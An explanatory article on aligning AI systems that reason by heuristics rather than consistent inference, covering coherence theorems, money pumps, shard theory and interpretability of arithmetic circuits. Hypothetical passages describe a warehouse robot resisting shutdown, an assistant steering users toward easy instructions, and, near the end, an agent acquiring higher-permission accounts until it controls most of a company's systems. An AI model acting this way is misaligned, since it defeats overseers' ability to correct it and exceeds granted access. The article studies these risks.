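# Alignment of AI systems that reason heuristically rather than by consistent inference

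## What heuristic and consistent reasoning are

AI alignment is the technical project of making an AI system reliably act in accordance with the values of one or more people. Much of the field's theory assumes an idealised system that has stable preferences, holds beliefs that obey the laws of probability, and takes whatever action follows from the two together. Real systems, including large language models, have limited computation and rely on rules of thumb learned in training, some of which contradict each other. A safety method can therefore rest on a false premise about how the system reasons. The question is which methods still work, and which dangers remain, when that happens.

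The most common premise is expected utility maximisation. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. For each action, an expected utility maximiser multiplies the number for each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It always takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a driver cares only about how many minutes a trip takes. The motorway takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes otherwise, which averages 24, and the back road always takes 25, so the maximiser takes the motorway. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that advanced AI systems will act as if they did this calculation. Many researchers have then treated alignment as the task of finding the right utility function for a maximiser, or of working around the dangers of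 maximisation.

This distinction can matter for corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) counts corrigibility as an open problem because a system has an incentive to resist, since for most goals it does less to bring the goal about once someone has switched it off or rewritten it. The argument assumes that the system compares futures with and without the shutdown on a single scale. A system that runs on a patchwork of rules may never make that comparison, or may make it only in some situations. But safeguards that assume a single scale don't cover such a system either. For example, a proof that any maximiser of some carefully designed utility function will accept shutdown doesn't apply to it, because it doesn't maximise that function.

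### One delivery route, planned two ways

A heuristic is a quick rule that usually gives an acceptable answer but isn't guaranteed to be right or to agree with other rules. For example, in the travelling salesman problem, a van has to leave its depot, visit every address on a list and return by the shortest route. An easy way to plan the trip is to go from each stop to the nearest address not yet visited. Johnson and McGeoch (1995), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, call this "perhaps the most natural heuristic" for the task.

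A small example shows both gaps. The depot is on a straight road, with stops 1 km and 5 km to the east and 2 km and 10 km to the west. The nearest-stop rule sends the van to the stop 1 km east, then 2 km west, then 5 km east, then 10 km west, and then home, for a total of 36 km. Driving to the eastern end, then to the western end, then home passes every stop in 30 km. The rule also finds this shorter loop if it starts at the western end instead of the depot, because it then takes the stops in order along the road before returning. The starting point therefore changes the rule's answer, even though it makes no difference to which loop is shortest.

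The rule still works well. On randomly scattered points, Johnson and McGeoch report loops about 25% longer than a computed lower bound on the shortest one, and a loop through a million points took two minutes on a mid-1990s machine. The rule also has a weak guarantee: if a detour is never shorter than going direct, its loop is at most four times the shortest for 100 stops and ten and a half times for a million. On some maps the ratio does keep growing as stops are added. The rule does worse when the distances are random numbers that fit no map, where its loops exceeded the lower bound by 130% at 100 stops and 410% at about 30,000. The same rule did well on maps, where two places close to a third are also close to each other, but that performance did not carry over to random distances.

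The other way to plan is to search for the shortest loop until every alternative is ruled out. This is consistent inference, which is reasoning whose conclusions never contradict one another and follow from the premises by logic or probability theory. Here the premises are the table of distances, and the conclusion is that no loop is shorter than the one found. Two exact planners with the same table must agree on the shortest length, wherever they start.

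Finding the shortest route can take a very long time. A depot and 19 addresses allow about 6 × 10^16 different loops, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need nearly two years. Better methods skip most of the checking, but the problem is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, the worst-case time of any exact method grows faster than any polynomial in the number of stops.

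Worst cases are not typical, though, and exact reasoning is sometimes quick. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* describes a walking-tour problem over 383 mountain peaks that an exact solver solved in 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer. The university's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents a much larger tour, with a proof that no shorter one exists. However, exact reasoning is not guaranteed to be quick on the next problem.

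### Why a limited reasoner cannot be fully consistent

A bounded agent has too little time, memory or computation for exact inference. Any physical agent is bounded once the problem is large enough. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the world itself is always large enough, because an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete model of it.

The storage needed for fully consistent beliefs grows very quickly with the number of propositions. Fifty yes-or-no propositions that matter to the van, such as whether a road is closed or a customer is at home, allow 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15. In general, fully consistent beliefs about them require a probability for every combination, and these probabilities must sum to one. The probability of any statement about the fifty is then the sum over the combinations that make it true. At eight bytes each,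 the numbers fill nine million gigabytes, and a fifty-first proposition doubles that. As with routes, some cases are easy. If all fifty propositions were independent, fifty numbers would be enough. But one snowstorm closes many roads and keeps many customers at home, so an agent that treats such propositions as independent to save time is using a heuristic.

Preferences can also be hard to compute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers road networks on which the shortest round trip is below some threshold. The preference is clear, but to find out which of two networks satisfies it, the person has to solve a travelling salesman problem for each. They also cite a 2022 result by Camara, which shows that an agent can compute consistent choices in reasonable time for some simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others. A bounded agent with one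 of these harder utility functions may have to choose between consistency and good results. It may approximate its utility function and sometimes break the rules of consistency, or it may keep the rules and give up on doing even approximately well by its original utility function.

That leaves the agent unsure of things that follow from what it already knows. The driver with a complete table of distances, for example, has all the data needed to work out the length of the shortest loop but still cannot state it. This is called logical uncertainty, and it comes from a lack of computation rather than a lack of data. Standard probability theory does not allow for it, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner, one who starts from a range of hypotheses and revises their probabilities by the rules as evidence comes in, knows every consequence of every belief from the outset.

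More computing power would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent and sufficiently rich system of axioms leaves some sentences undecided, and no consistent, computable extension of the system decides them all. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with everything a sufficiently rich theory implies, although there are consistent assignments that no machine can compute.

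The computable approach lets an agent correct its beliefs each time it proves something new, but the plain version works badly. None of the agent's initial hypotheses is correct, and its beliefs swing back and forth instead of settling. Human mathematicians hold sensible opinions about unproved conjectures, so a better standard should exist. Logical induction, which requires only that beliefs withstand bets that can be computed quickly, is an early candidate.

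### Four things called coherence

Calling an AI system coherent or incoherent can mean any of four things, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Preferences are coherent if a single utility function can represent them, meaning that the agent chooses as if it maximised the function's expected value. For gambles with known odds, a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that this is possible when four conditions hold. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. Its preferences must vary continuously with the odds, and mixing the same third outcome into both gambles must not change which one it prefers. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A breaks the second condition, and a trader can sell it the same three things in a circle, at a profit each time (a money pump).

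Coherent beliefs are degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. A dispatcher who thinks a bridge is 70% likely to be open and 40% likely to be closed has incoherent beliefs, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100%.

Consistency can also mean giving the same answer across repeated runs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask models each question at least 30 times and calculate what share of the error comes from variation between runs rather than from a constant mistake. They call this share error-incoherence.

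Finally, a system's effort over a long task is coherent if all the steps serve the same end. Hägele and colleagues observe that the standard story of a misaligned AI, which seizes power because power helps it reach its goal, assumes a system that keeps optimising coherently over a long horizon. A model's answers to short questions are only indirect evidence of this coherence of effort.

In the ideal reasoner all this hangs together. Demski and Garrabrant note that one classic argument for Bayesian beliefs is precisely that any other way of updating sets the agent's actions on Monday at least a little at cross purposes with its actions on Tuesday. In bounded systems the four come apart easily:

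- A program with circular preferences written into it gives the same answer every time anyone asks. It is perfectly steady across runs, and its preferences are incoherent.
- The nearest-stop rule, started from the depot, produces the same 36 km route on every run. Within that route the van drives back and forth past its own depot.
- A dispatcher can rank gambles flawlessly when the odds are printed on them and still hold beliefs about the bridge that add up to 110%. (Later versions of the theorem drop the printed odds and derive the agent's probabilities from its choices, and there the preferences cannot be coherent unless the beliefs are.)
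- A system might draw a goal at random at the start of each run and pursue it single-mindedly for a month. Across runs it would look like noise, but each run on its own would be wholly coherent.

The last of these is hard to use for judging safety, because any single run could still be the dangerous kind even when the score for variation between runs is high.

### Inconsistent, incompetent or merely complicated

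An inconsistent system can still perform well, as the van's nearest-stop rule does when it contradicts itself but plans decent routes. A system whose answers vary between runs can also be more accurate than one whose answers don't. Suppose one system predicts every arrival ten minutes too early, while another is right on average but misses by five minutes each time, sometimes early and sometimes late. Measured by squared error, as is usual, the second system has a quarter of the first's error, and all of its error comes from inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues stress that a model can have both a lower error rate and a higher error-incoherence than another, and they find such cases among real models.

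Consistency does not imply competence either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following several earlier critics, note that even an "agent" that does nothing counts as maximising some utility function, such as one that ranks doing nothing above everything else.

It is harder to avoid calling a system inconsistent when its values are consistent but complicated. If a bank closes early on Saturdays, a courier who serves it before the bakery that day, but after the bakery on weekdays, has not reversed any preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant whose reward depends on the instruction it is currently following, so its goals seem to change with each prompt. But if it cares about the sum of its rewards over all the instructions it will ever receive, it has a single utility function and a reason to steer its users towards instructions that are easy to satisfy. Someone who assumed the assistant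 only had reflexes would not look for this incentive.

A person can also lack a preference between two options. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may neither prefer one to the other nor find them equally good. Their preferences are not coherent in the sense above, which requires them to rank any two options. But they have not contradicted themselves, and many decision theorists see nothing irrational in lacking such a preference.

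These distinctions are meaningful only if someone fixes in advance what counts as the same option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that for any series of actions, there is a degenerate utility function that assigns a value of one to that series alone. An observer with enough freedom to redescribe the options can therefore describe even the most erratic system as consistent, but the description won't predict what the system does next. A claim that a system is coherent is worth testing when the observer describes the system's options and goals beforehand, and simply enough that its next choice could prove the claim wrong.

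## Whether capable systems must become consistent

Many alignment researchers accept that today's systems are inconsistent but expect more capable ones to become consistent. They argue that inconsistency wastes money, time or whatever else a system values, and that a capable system would avoid this waste. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2007. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, later developed it in essays such as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.

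The argument is about dominated strategies. An agent follows one when some available alternative never does worse by the agent's own standards and sometimes does better. The reasoning then goes:

1. An agent that does not act like an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent will act like an expected utility maximiser.

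If this argument works, researchers can predict that capable machines will be consistent without knowing how anyone will build them. Many also predict that such a machine would gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal, but that further prediction needs its own defence.

### The axioms and two ways to lose money

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes "acts like an expected utility maximiser" precise. Write A ≽ B if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ≻ B if it strictly prefers A. Write pA + (1−p)C for a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Preferences are coherent if and only if they meet the theorem's four conditions, or axioms, which in symbols are:

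- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, for which pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

As an example of the money pump, suppose the agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay $1 to swap anything for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader sells it C for A plus $1, then B for C plus $1, then A for B plus $1. The agent now has A again and is $3 poorer. It could have kept A and its money by refusing every trade, so its strategy was dominated.

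Inconsistent beliefs can also lead to a sure loss, through a set of bets that philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and its negation a probability of 0.5, and treats these as fair prices for bets that pay 1. It buys a bet on the claim for 0.60 and a bet on the negation for 0.50. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so the agent has spent 1.10 to get back 1. If its probabilities were instead 0.4 and 0.5, a bookmaker could buy both bets from it for 0.90 and collect 1. The agent is safe from both kinds of loss only if the two probabilities add up to exactly 1.

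### Whether inconsistency always costs something

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that nobody has proved the general claim these examples suggest. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and later versions, such as Savage's, connect the axioms to a utility function but contain nothing about losses. Dutch books do involve sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs, so an agent with consistent probabilities can still have circular preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to proving the claim. It shows that the undominated policies (rules for choosing an action after each observation) are those that maximise expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

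The remaining arguments are money-pump arguments like the three trades above, which depend on assumptions about how an agent behaves over a series of offers. The most thorough set is in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. He argues for completeness first, and his arguments for the other three axioms depend on it.

An agent violates completeness when it has a preferential gap, like the person torn between political freedom and material security. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent that liked them equally would prefer the egg if a dollar were added to it, but an agent with a preferential gap may still prefer neither.

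A trader can try to exploit the gap in the agent's preferences. The agent starts with the egg, and the trader offers the album for it. The agent has no preference between them, so it might accept. The trader then offers the egg back, minus a dollar. The agent has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar either, so it might accept again and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to take an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading away the egg, it would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. It loses nothing by refusing, because it didn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

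Thornley shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up X to reach a choice between Y and Z. It would do so only if at least one of them is no worse than X. Now suppose the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, but the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so the agent would never have given X up.

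Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Petersen (2023) formalized this idea as a choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. Decision theorists who see nothing irrational in incomplete preferences require only that they could be completed without contradiction.

This refutes the claim that every agent outside expected utility theory is liable to follow dominated strategies, but circular preferences are still a problem. The simple money pump works only on an agent that considers each offer separately. An agent that knew about all three trades would buy C and then stop, because buying B would lead it on to A, and it prefers C to A. Gustafsson's more elaborate pumps are meant to exploit agents with this kind of foresight. Nobody has found a money pump for violations of the continuity axiom. *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (Bales, 2025) describes an agent that would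 pay a penny to remove a risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion, which may be odd but doesn't guarantee a loss.

Thornley does not dispute that some theorems are relevant to coherence. A critic in the discussion of his essay asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley replied that he was working on it, and he has since proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build agents that don't resist shutdown. Showing that such an agent is possible would not show that ordinary training would produce one.

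### Whether a capable agent would bother

A capable agent might also be open to exploitation and not fix the weakness. Bales compares the benefits of fixing it with the drawbacks, and doubts that it is worth fixing.

The benefits of consistency depend on someone setting up trades that exploit inconsistency. That person has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to offer. Such a person may have easier methods, such as lying, using better information or making threats, which also work on agents with perfectly coherent preferences. Becoming consistent also takes computation. Given Camara's result that many utility functions are too hard to maximise coherently, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is not always a rational use of limited resources. Instead of removing contradictions, an agent could spend the same effort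 learning how markets work, which might protect its money better.

Bales also points to company boards, whose majority votes can be inconsistent even when each member is consistent. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is the same circle as in the money pump. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of them still decide by majority vote. I would not put too much weight on this example, since a board rarely votes on the same three plans in a circle and nobody charges it a fee each time. But Bales's point is more or less that such circles are rarely exploited in practice.

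Defenders of the coherence argument answer that an agent can waste resources even when nobody is exploiting it. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent trades five apples for something on Monday, swaps that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then swaps the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall. If developers train the agent on how many apples it ends up with, training will tend to remove that pattern. This will make neighbouring decisions fit together, though it won't turn the agent into a perfect maximiser. If enough decisions fit together, the agent's behaviour as a whole will serve roughly one goal.

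*Coherence of Caches and Agents* illustrates why local repair is feasible with a program that stores Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. If three consecutive entries are 3, 5 and 11, there is an error, because 3 and 5 make 8. Detecting it takes only those three entries, however long the list is. An agent that stores estimates of how good each situation is can check them in a similar way. Suppose a delivery van's planner estimates that the depot is 20 minutes from the customer, but that a junction five minutes from the depot is 12 minutes from the customer. Going through the junction would take 17 minutes, so the planner can detect the conflict without planning every route in the city.

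Local repair has limits, though. A set of estimates can be consistent and wrong, as with the entries 4, 7 and 11, which pass the check but don't belong in the list. Training also fixes only the conflicts that come up during training, so a system could end up very consistent about common purchases and still contradict itself about rare ones. Bales accepts a weak conclusion along these lines, that the threat of exploitation pushes advanced systems closer to expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk.

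### Any behaviour fits some utility function

According to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, we can predict very little about a capable system's behaviour from the fact that it maximises expected utility, because the construction that makes a do-nothing agent a maximiser works for any behaviour. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let U(h, a) equal 1 if a is the action the agent would take after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the top score at every step. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises its U as perfectly as a chess program does, but it doesn't try to gather resources or prevent anyone from switching it off.

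The money pump can be explained away in the same way. An agent that pays to trade A for C, C for B and B for A may prefer C at noon, B at one o'clock and A at two. If so, it has spent money to end up where it started without being tricked, like someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) argues that Shah is broadly correct, but that the issue is more complex than he presents it.

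Shah's and Thornley's points together pose a problem for the coherence argument. If options can include whole histories, every agent is a maximiser, so the conclusion is trivially true. If options are plain things like eggs and albums, some agents are not maximisers, and the argument depends on showing that those agents lose out. Thornley's rule shows that some of them need not.

The argument that coherent systems are dangerous also assumes that the system has preferences about how the world turns out, rather than about, say, performing a certain series of twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's reasoning technically sound but argues that he misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Training may well supply that connection, since developers often reward systems for results. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed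 systems, but he denies that the theorem is a reason to expect it.

### Pressure instead of proof

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks much of this dispute is about the wrong question. Shah shows that coherence doesn't logically rule out any behaviour, but coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others.

Grace also distinguishes between looking coherent and being coherent, which depends on whether actions fit the preferences that actually produce them. Two couples might each be sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to go to the mountains, the other wants to go to the sea, and neither will give way. An observer could describe both couples as wanting to stay put, but the second couple will probably leave once the argument is over.

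Her other example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the morning classes. Although an observer could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence first, the assistant has wasted a dollar a week if it really wants its user to have both a good membership and more money. In that case, somebody has a reason to change the assistant.

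Grace expects such changes to make a system more goal-directed. Suppose a system is willing to trade anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. When it resolves the inconsistency, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is very unlikely to start valuing some exact sequence of trades. The new system has much the same goals as the old one and wastes less in pursuing them. She cautions that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward consistency is, and that humans, after hundreds of thousands of years, still violate the axioms in well-known experiments.

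Pressure to become consistent could come from the agent itself, from the people who build it, or from competition with other agents. These three sources lead to quite different predictions. Grace lists them all but works through only the agent's own reasons.

If the pressure to become consistent comes from the agent itself, it should appear only in systems that can notice their own contradictions, are motivated to resolve them, and are able to. A system with no memory of its earlier choices can't notice that its current ones conflict with them. If the same system were given a long memory and the ability to edit its own instructions, it might become more consistent after release, and safety tests done before release would miss the change.

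Pressure from developers should produce consistency where they measure it and where users complain. A company will fix the gym assistant because customers are losing money, but it may never discover that the assistant's views on rare moral dilemmas go in a circle. Developers also want the system to agree with them, and a consistent system may not. Grace's example is an agent that values red balls at 15 on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days. The agent isn't contradicting itself, but an owner who would never pay more than 13 has a reason to correct it. Developers could even push against consistency. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want some systems to have incomplete preferences deliberately, because people haven't yet decided how to weigh, for example, political freedom against material security, and a system that had settled the question could steer them towards its own answer.

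Competition should push systems toward consistency mainly about things that other agents can take. A trading system will soon lose its money if others can exploit its inconsistent preferences, so the systems that survive will probably be consistent about money and computing power, and perhaps about little else. Even this is uncertain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Laibson and Yariv (2007) on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences break the consistency axioms, and von Widekind (2008) on how such preferences can survive evolution.

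### Whether an inconsistent agent would want to change

An agent with contradictory preferences may have no reason, by its own standards, to get rid of them. Grace raises this further problem with the prediction about self-correction in a footnote but sets it aside.

If an agent regards an apple as worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2, then $1 is as good to it as $2, because each is as good as an apple. It can't complain about losing a dollar, since it values both amounts equally. An agent with circular preferences, by contrast, does prefer having A and its money to having A and being $3 poorer, which counts against its behaviour. But it also approved of each of the three trades that got it there, and it isn't clear why the comparison between the start and the end should outweigh the three in between.

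To escape the circle, the agent also has to give up at least one of its three preferences. Suppose it builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to trade C for A, which makes things worse by the original agent's preferences. Bales counts this among the disadvantages of becoming coherent.

I don't think this shows that agents won't reform. People who notice that they are going in circles usually try to stop, and Grace guesses that AI systems often would too. But that guess is based on how people behave, not on the theorems. Pressure from developers and competitors doesn't depend on a system trying to correct itself. A developer can retrain a system that doesn't try, and a trading system that doesn't try can still go bankrupt.

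### How far the pressure could go

Even if capable systems face real pressure to become more consistent, they might remain far from fully consistent. Some researchers use the term "strong coherence" for a system that comes close to always maximising one fixed utility function over states of the world. Restricting the function to states excludes Shah's construction, so the claim that advanced AI will be strongly coherent could turn out to be false.

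Sceptics think capable systems probably don't have to become consistent. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but it produced creatures that want food, safety and company, and how much they want each depends on the situation. Training a neural network also keeps whatever patterns of thought led to reward in the past, and there is no obvious reason why these should form a single goal. A system with changeable values might not try to make them permanent, just as most people would refuse a pill that made them maximise some simple function for the rest of their lives.

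Defenders reply that people can't rewrite their brains, so the human case is weak evidence about systems that can edit themselves. They also argue that parts of a mind get more done when they work together than when they work against each other, so a collection of learned rules might gradually merge around a common goal. A system also doesn't have to be perfectly coherent to be a problem. Full coherence requires too much computation for any real system, but a system could fall short of it and still be far more consistent than the people trying to control it.

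The disagreement is harder to settle because an inconsistent system could build a consistent one. Humans are inconsistent, and they have built game-playing programs whose only goal is to win. Sceptics respond that nobody can write a generally capable maximiser by hand, and that training, which is how developers get capable systems, doesn't produce one. But a developer, or an AI system doing a developer's work, could take a capable planner with no fixed goal and put it in a loop that scores each plan against a fixed goal and carries out the best. The resulting agent might be clumsy at first, but it would have one stable aim even if the planner inside it never became consistent.

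## How a collection of learned rules can still pursue goals

A developer who puts a planner in a loop with a fixed goal knows where the goal is, because they wrote it. Ordinary training might instead produce a system whose decisions come from many learned rules, with no goal written down anywhere. A system without a goal has no obvious reason to gather power, but a system without a written goal may still pursue one, depending on how its rules work together.

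### Three pictures of a trained system

Suppose a warehouse robot earned a reward during training for each parcel it delivered. Researchers might picture the result in three ways.

- **Unconnected rules.** When the battery falls below 20%, the robot drives to the north corner, where the charger stands. When it sees a parcel, it picks it up. The robot delivers parcels, but nothing inside it represents delivery as something to bring about.
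- **Competing shards.** A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active only in certain contexts. A parcel in view activates a shard that favours plans ending in a delivery, and a low battery activates one that favours plans ending at a charger. The robot's plan is a compromise between the active shards.
- **A planner with one goal.** The robot predicts how many parcels each plan would deliver and carries out the best one. It charges its battery only because a robot with a flat battery delivers nothing.

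All three robots might behave identically in the training warehouse, but they behave differently when someone moves the charger to the south corner. The robot with unconnected rules drives to the empty north corner and stops. The shard robot looks for the charger, but only once its battery is low. The planner might charge on a quiet morning because it predicts a busy afternoon.

The three robots also differ when a worker reaches for the off switch. The robot with unconnected rules does nothing, unless training happened to give it a rule for hands near switches. The shard robot might resist if an active shard favours a plan that the shutdown would spoil. The planner has a reason to resist whenever staying on means more parcels.

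### How training could produce each one

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make rewarded actions more likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes the "model-free" version, in which the system learns from experience which actions earn a high reward in which situations. The reward changes the parameters, but the system doesn't have to end up aiming for it.

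Whether training produces fixed rules or a general ability to plan depends on what the training situations require. If the charger never moves, the rule "drive to the north corner" gets as much reward as searching for the charger and takes less computation. If the charger moves every day, only a robot that can find chargers will do well. If the maps, jobs and obstacles also keep changing, separate rules for every combination would be impractical, and a general ability to plan would lead to more reward. The network can learn to plan even if nobody programmed a planner. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, "model-free" describes how the behaviour changes during training and doesn't specify what computation produces it.

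Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory to explain how human values form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research group where Turner was then working, gives the example of someone whose brain registers a reward when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time this produces a friendship shard, which influences the person's decisions when friends are involved. The person ends up caring about the friend rather than the reward signal in their own brain.

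Shard theory applies to AI by analogy. The host of the podcast AXRP (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, described it as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. The analogy suggests that a trained system will care about things in its model of the world, such as parcels, and will care about several of them at once. But the early version of the theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network, which makes it hard to test whether a particular system has shards or just behaves as if it did.

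### Rules from human text and rules that save effort

Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of people's rules of thumb. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, distinguish rules that a model absorbs by imitation from rules that it uses to save effort. A model may apply an imitated rule anywhere, even when it has computation to spare. If it uses rules to save effort, it should work through easy problems properly and take shortcuts only on hard ones. In their example, such a model would play noughts and crosses perfectly but rely on rules of thumb in 100-dimensional chess.

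Mukherjee and Chang tested a language model on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the classic version, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda and say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When they changed Linda's name, the model made no mistakes in 100 trials.

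They then had another copy of the model invent a person with an occupation and an interest, and write a short paragraph that reflected only the interest. The test model had to judge whether the paragraph's author was more likely to have the occupation, or to have both the occupation and the interest. It chose both in 73% of trials. When asked instead which of two such people was more likely to have written the paragraph, it chose the more specific person in 96% of trials. The model had apparently learned the answer to the famous puzzle without learning to apply the principle elsewhere, but it corrected itself when reminded that anyone who fits the narrower description also fits the broader one.

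In a separate reasoning game, the model did the full calculation when the load was light and switched abruptly to simple rules when it became too heavy. Mukherjee and Chang interpret the conjunction errors as imitation and this switch as effort-saving. The effort-saving interpretation seems better supported, because they varied the load and saw the behaviour change. A 96% error rate shows that the model judged by resemblance, but not whether it learned to do so by copying people or because it was useful in training.

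If a system takes shortcuts only under heavy load, a safety test made up of short, easy tasks will show careful reasoning every time.

### Evidence from inside the networks

Researchers can also look for rules in a network's internal computation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models solve simple arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. The models, released between 2021 and 2024, were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3.

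To find which components of a model do arithmetic, researchers ran it on a problem it got right and replaced one component's activity with that component's activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If this pushed the model away from the correct answer and towards the other problem's answer, the component mattered. This let them identify a circuit, a small set of components that carries out the task. When they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the correct answer.

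About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the arithmetic right in the later layers of Llama 3 8B, where the model forms its answer. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range a more likely output. Others respond when one of the two numbers in the problem is even or falls within a certain range.

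Rough rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose a network is computing 226 − 68. One neuron boosts numbers from 150 to 180, another boosts numbers from 140 to 160, and a third boosts numbers that end in 8. Only the correct answer, 158, is boosted by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side and in no particular order.

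The researchers used an automatic test to match 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. To check that the rules produced the answers, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. The drop was only partial because several other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

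Problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The rules also did not replace an earlier method during training. In Pythia, for which researchers have saved copies from throughout training, the same kind of mechanism already explained most of the accuracy of the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic.

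These results from four models can't settle how newer models do arithmetic, let alone how they pursue tasks. The four models answered in one step, and a model that writes out its working could follow a procedure that its one-step circuit lacks. They also processed a number like 226 as a single unit, and Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that processes digits separately might work differently. The researchers chose the categories of rule themselves, so they could have missed a pattern that people don't recognise. Earlier studies had also found genuine algorithms in small networks trained only on one kind of arithmetic.

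We also can't tell from them which of the three warehouse robots a system resembles. A network of rough rules can subtract correctly most of the time, even though subtraction is an orderly operation. In principle, neurons that apply rough rules could also work together to predict outcomes and compare plans. We would learn more about a robot's goals by moving the charger than by listing its neurons' rules.

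### "It only follows heuristics, so it won't seek power"

Some critics of AI risk arguments use the shard picture to argue that advanced systems won't seek power. They say a system driven by competing, context-dependent rules won't pursue any goal indefinitely, because other rules take over when the context changes. Such a system therefore wouldn't keep gathering resources or control as a single-minded maximiser would.

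Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system can respond to incentives without being perfectly rational. Their paper is about hypothetical systems that outperform humans at virtually all intellectual work, and they expect such systems to be able to plan because planning is useful across many tasks. A system that can plan can work out that money, access or staying switched on would help with what it is doing, even if it has no single lifelong goal. The shard robot, for example, could work this out during one delivery.

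A system that can't plan at all could still seek power, because training keeps useful rules and some useful rules involve gaining power. For example, a software agent might learn to look for another account with more permissions whenever it lacks access to a file. That rule would help it finish many tasks, and an agent that kept following it could end up with access to most of a company's systems without ever representing that access as a goal.

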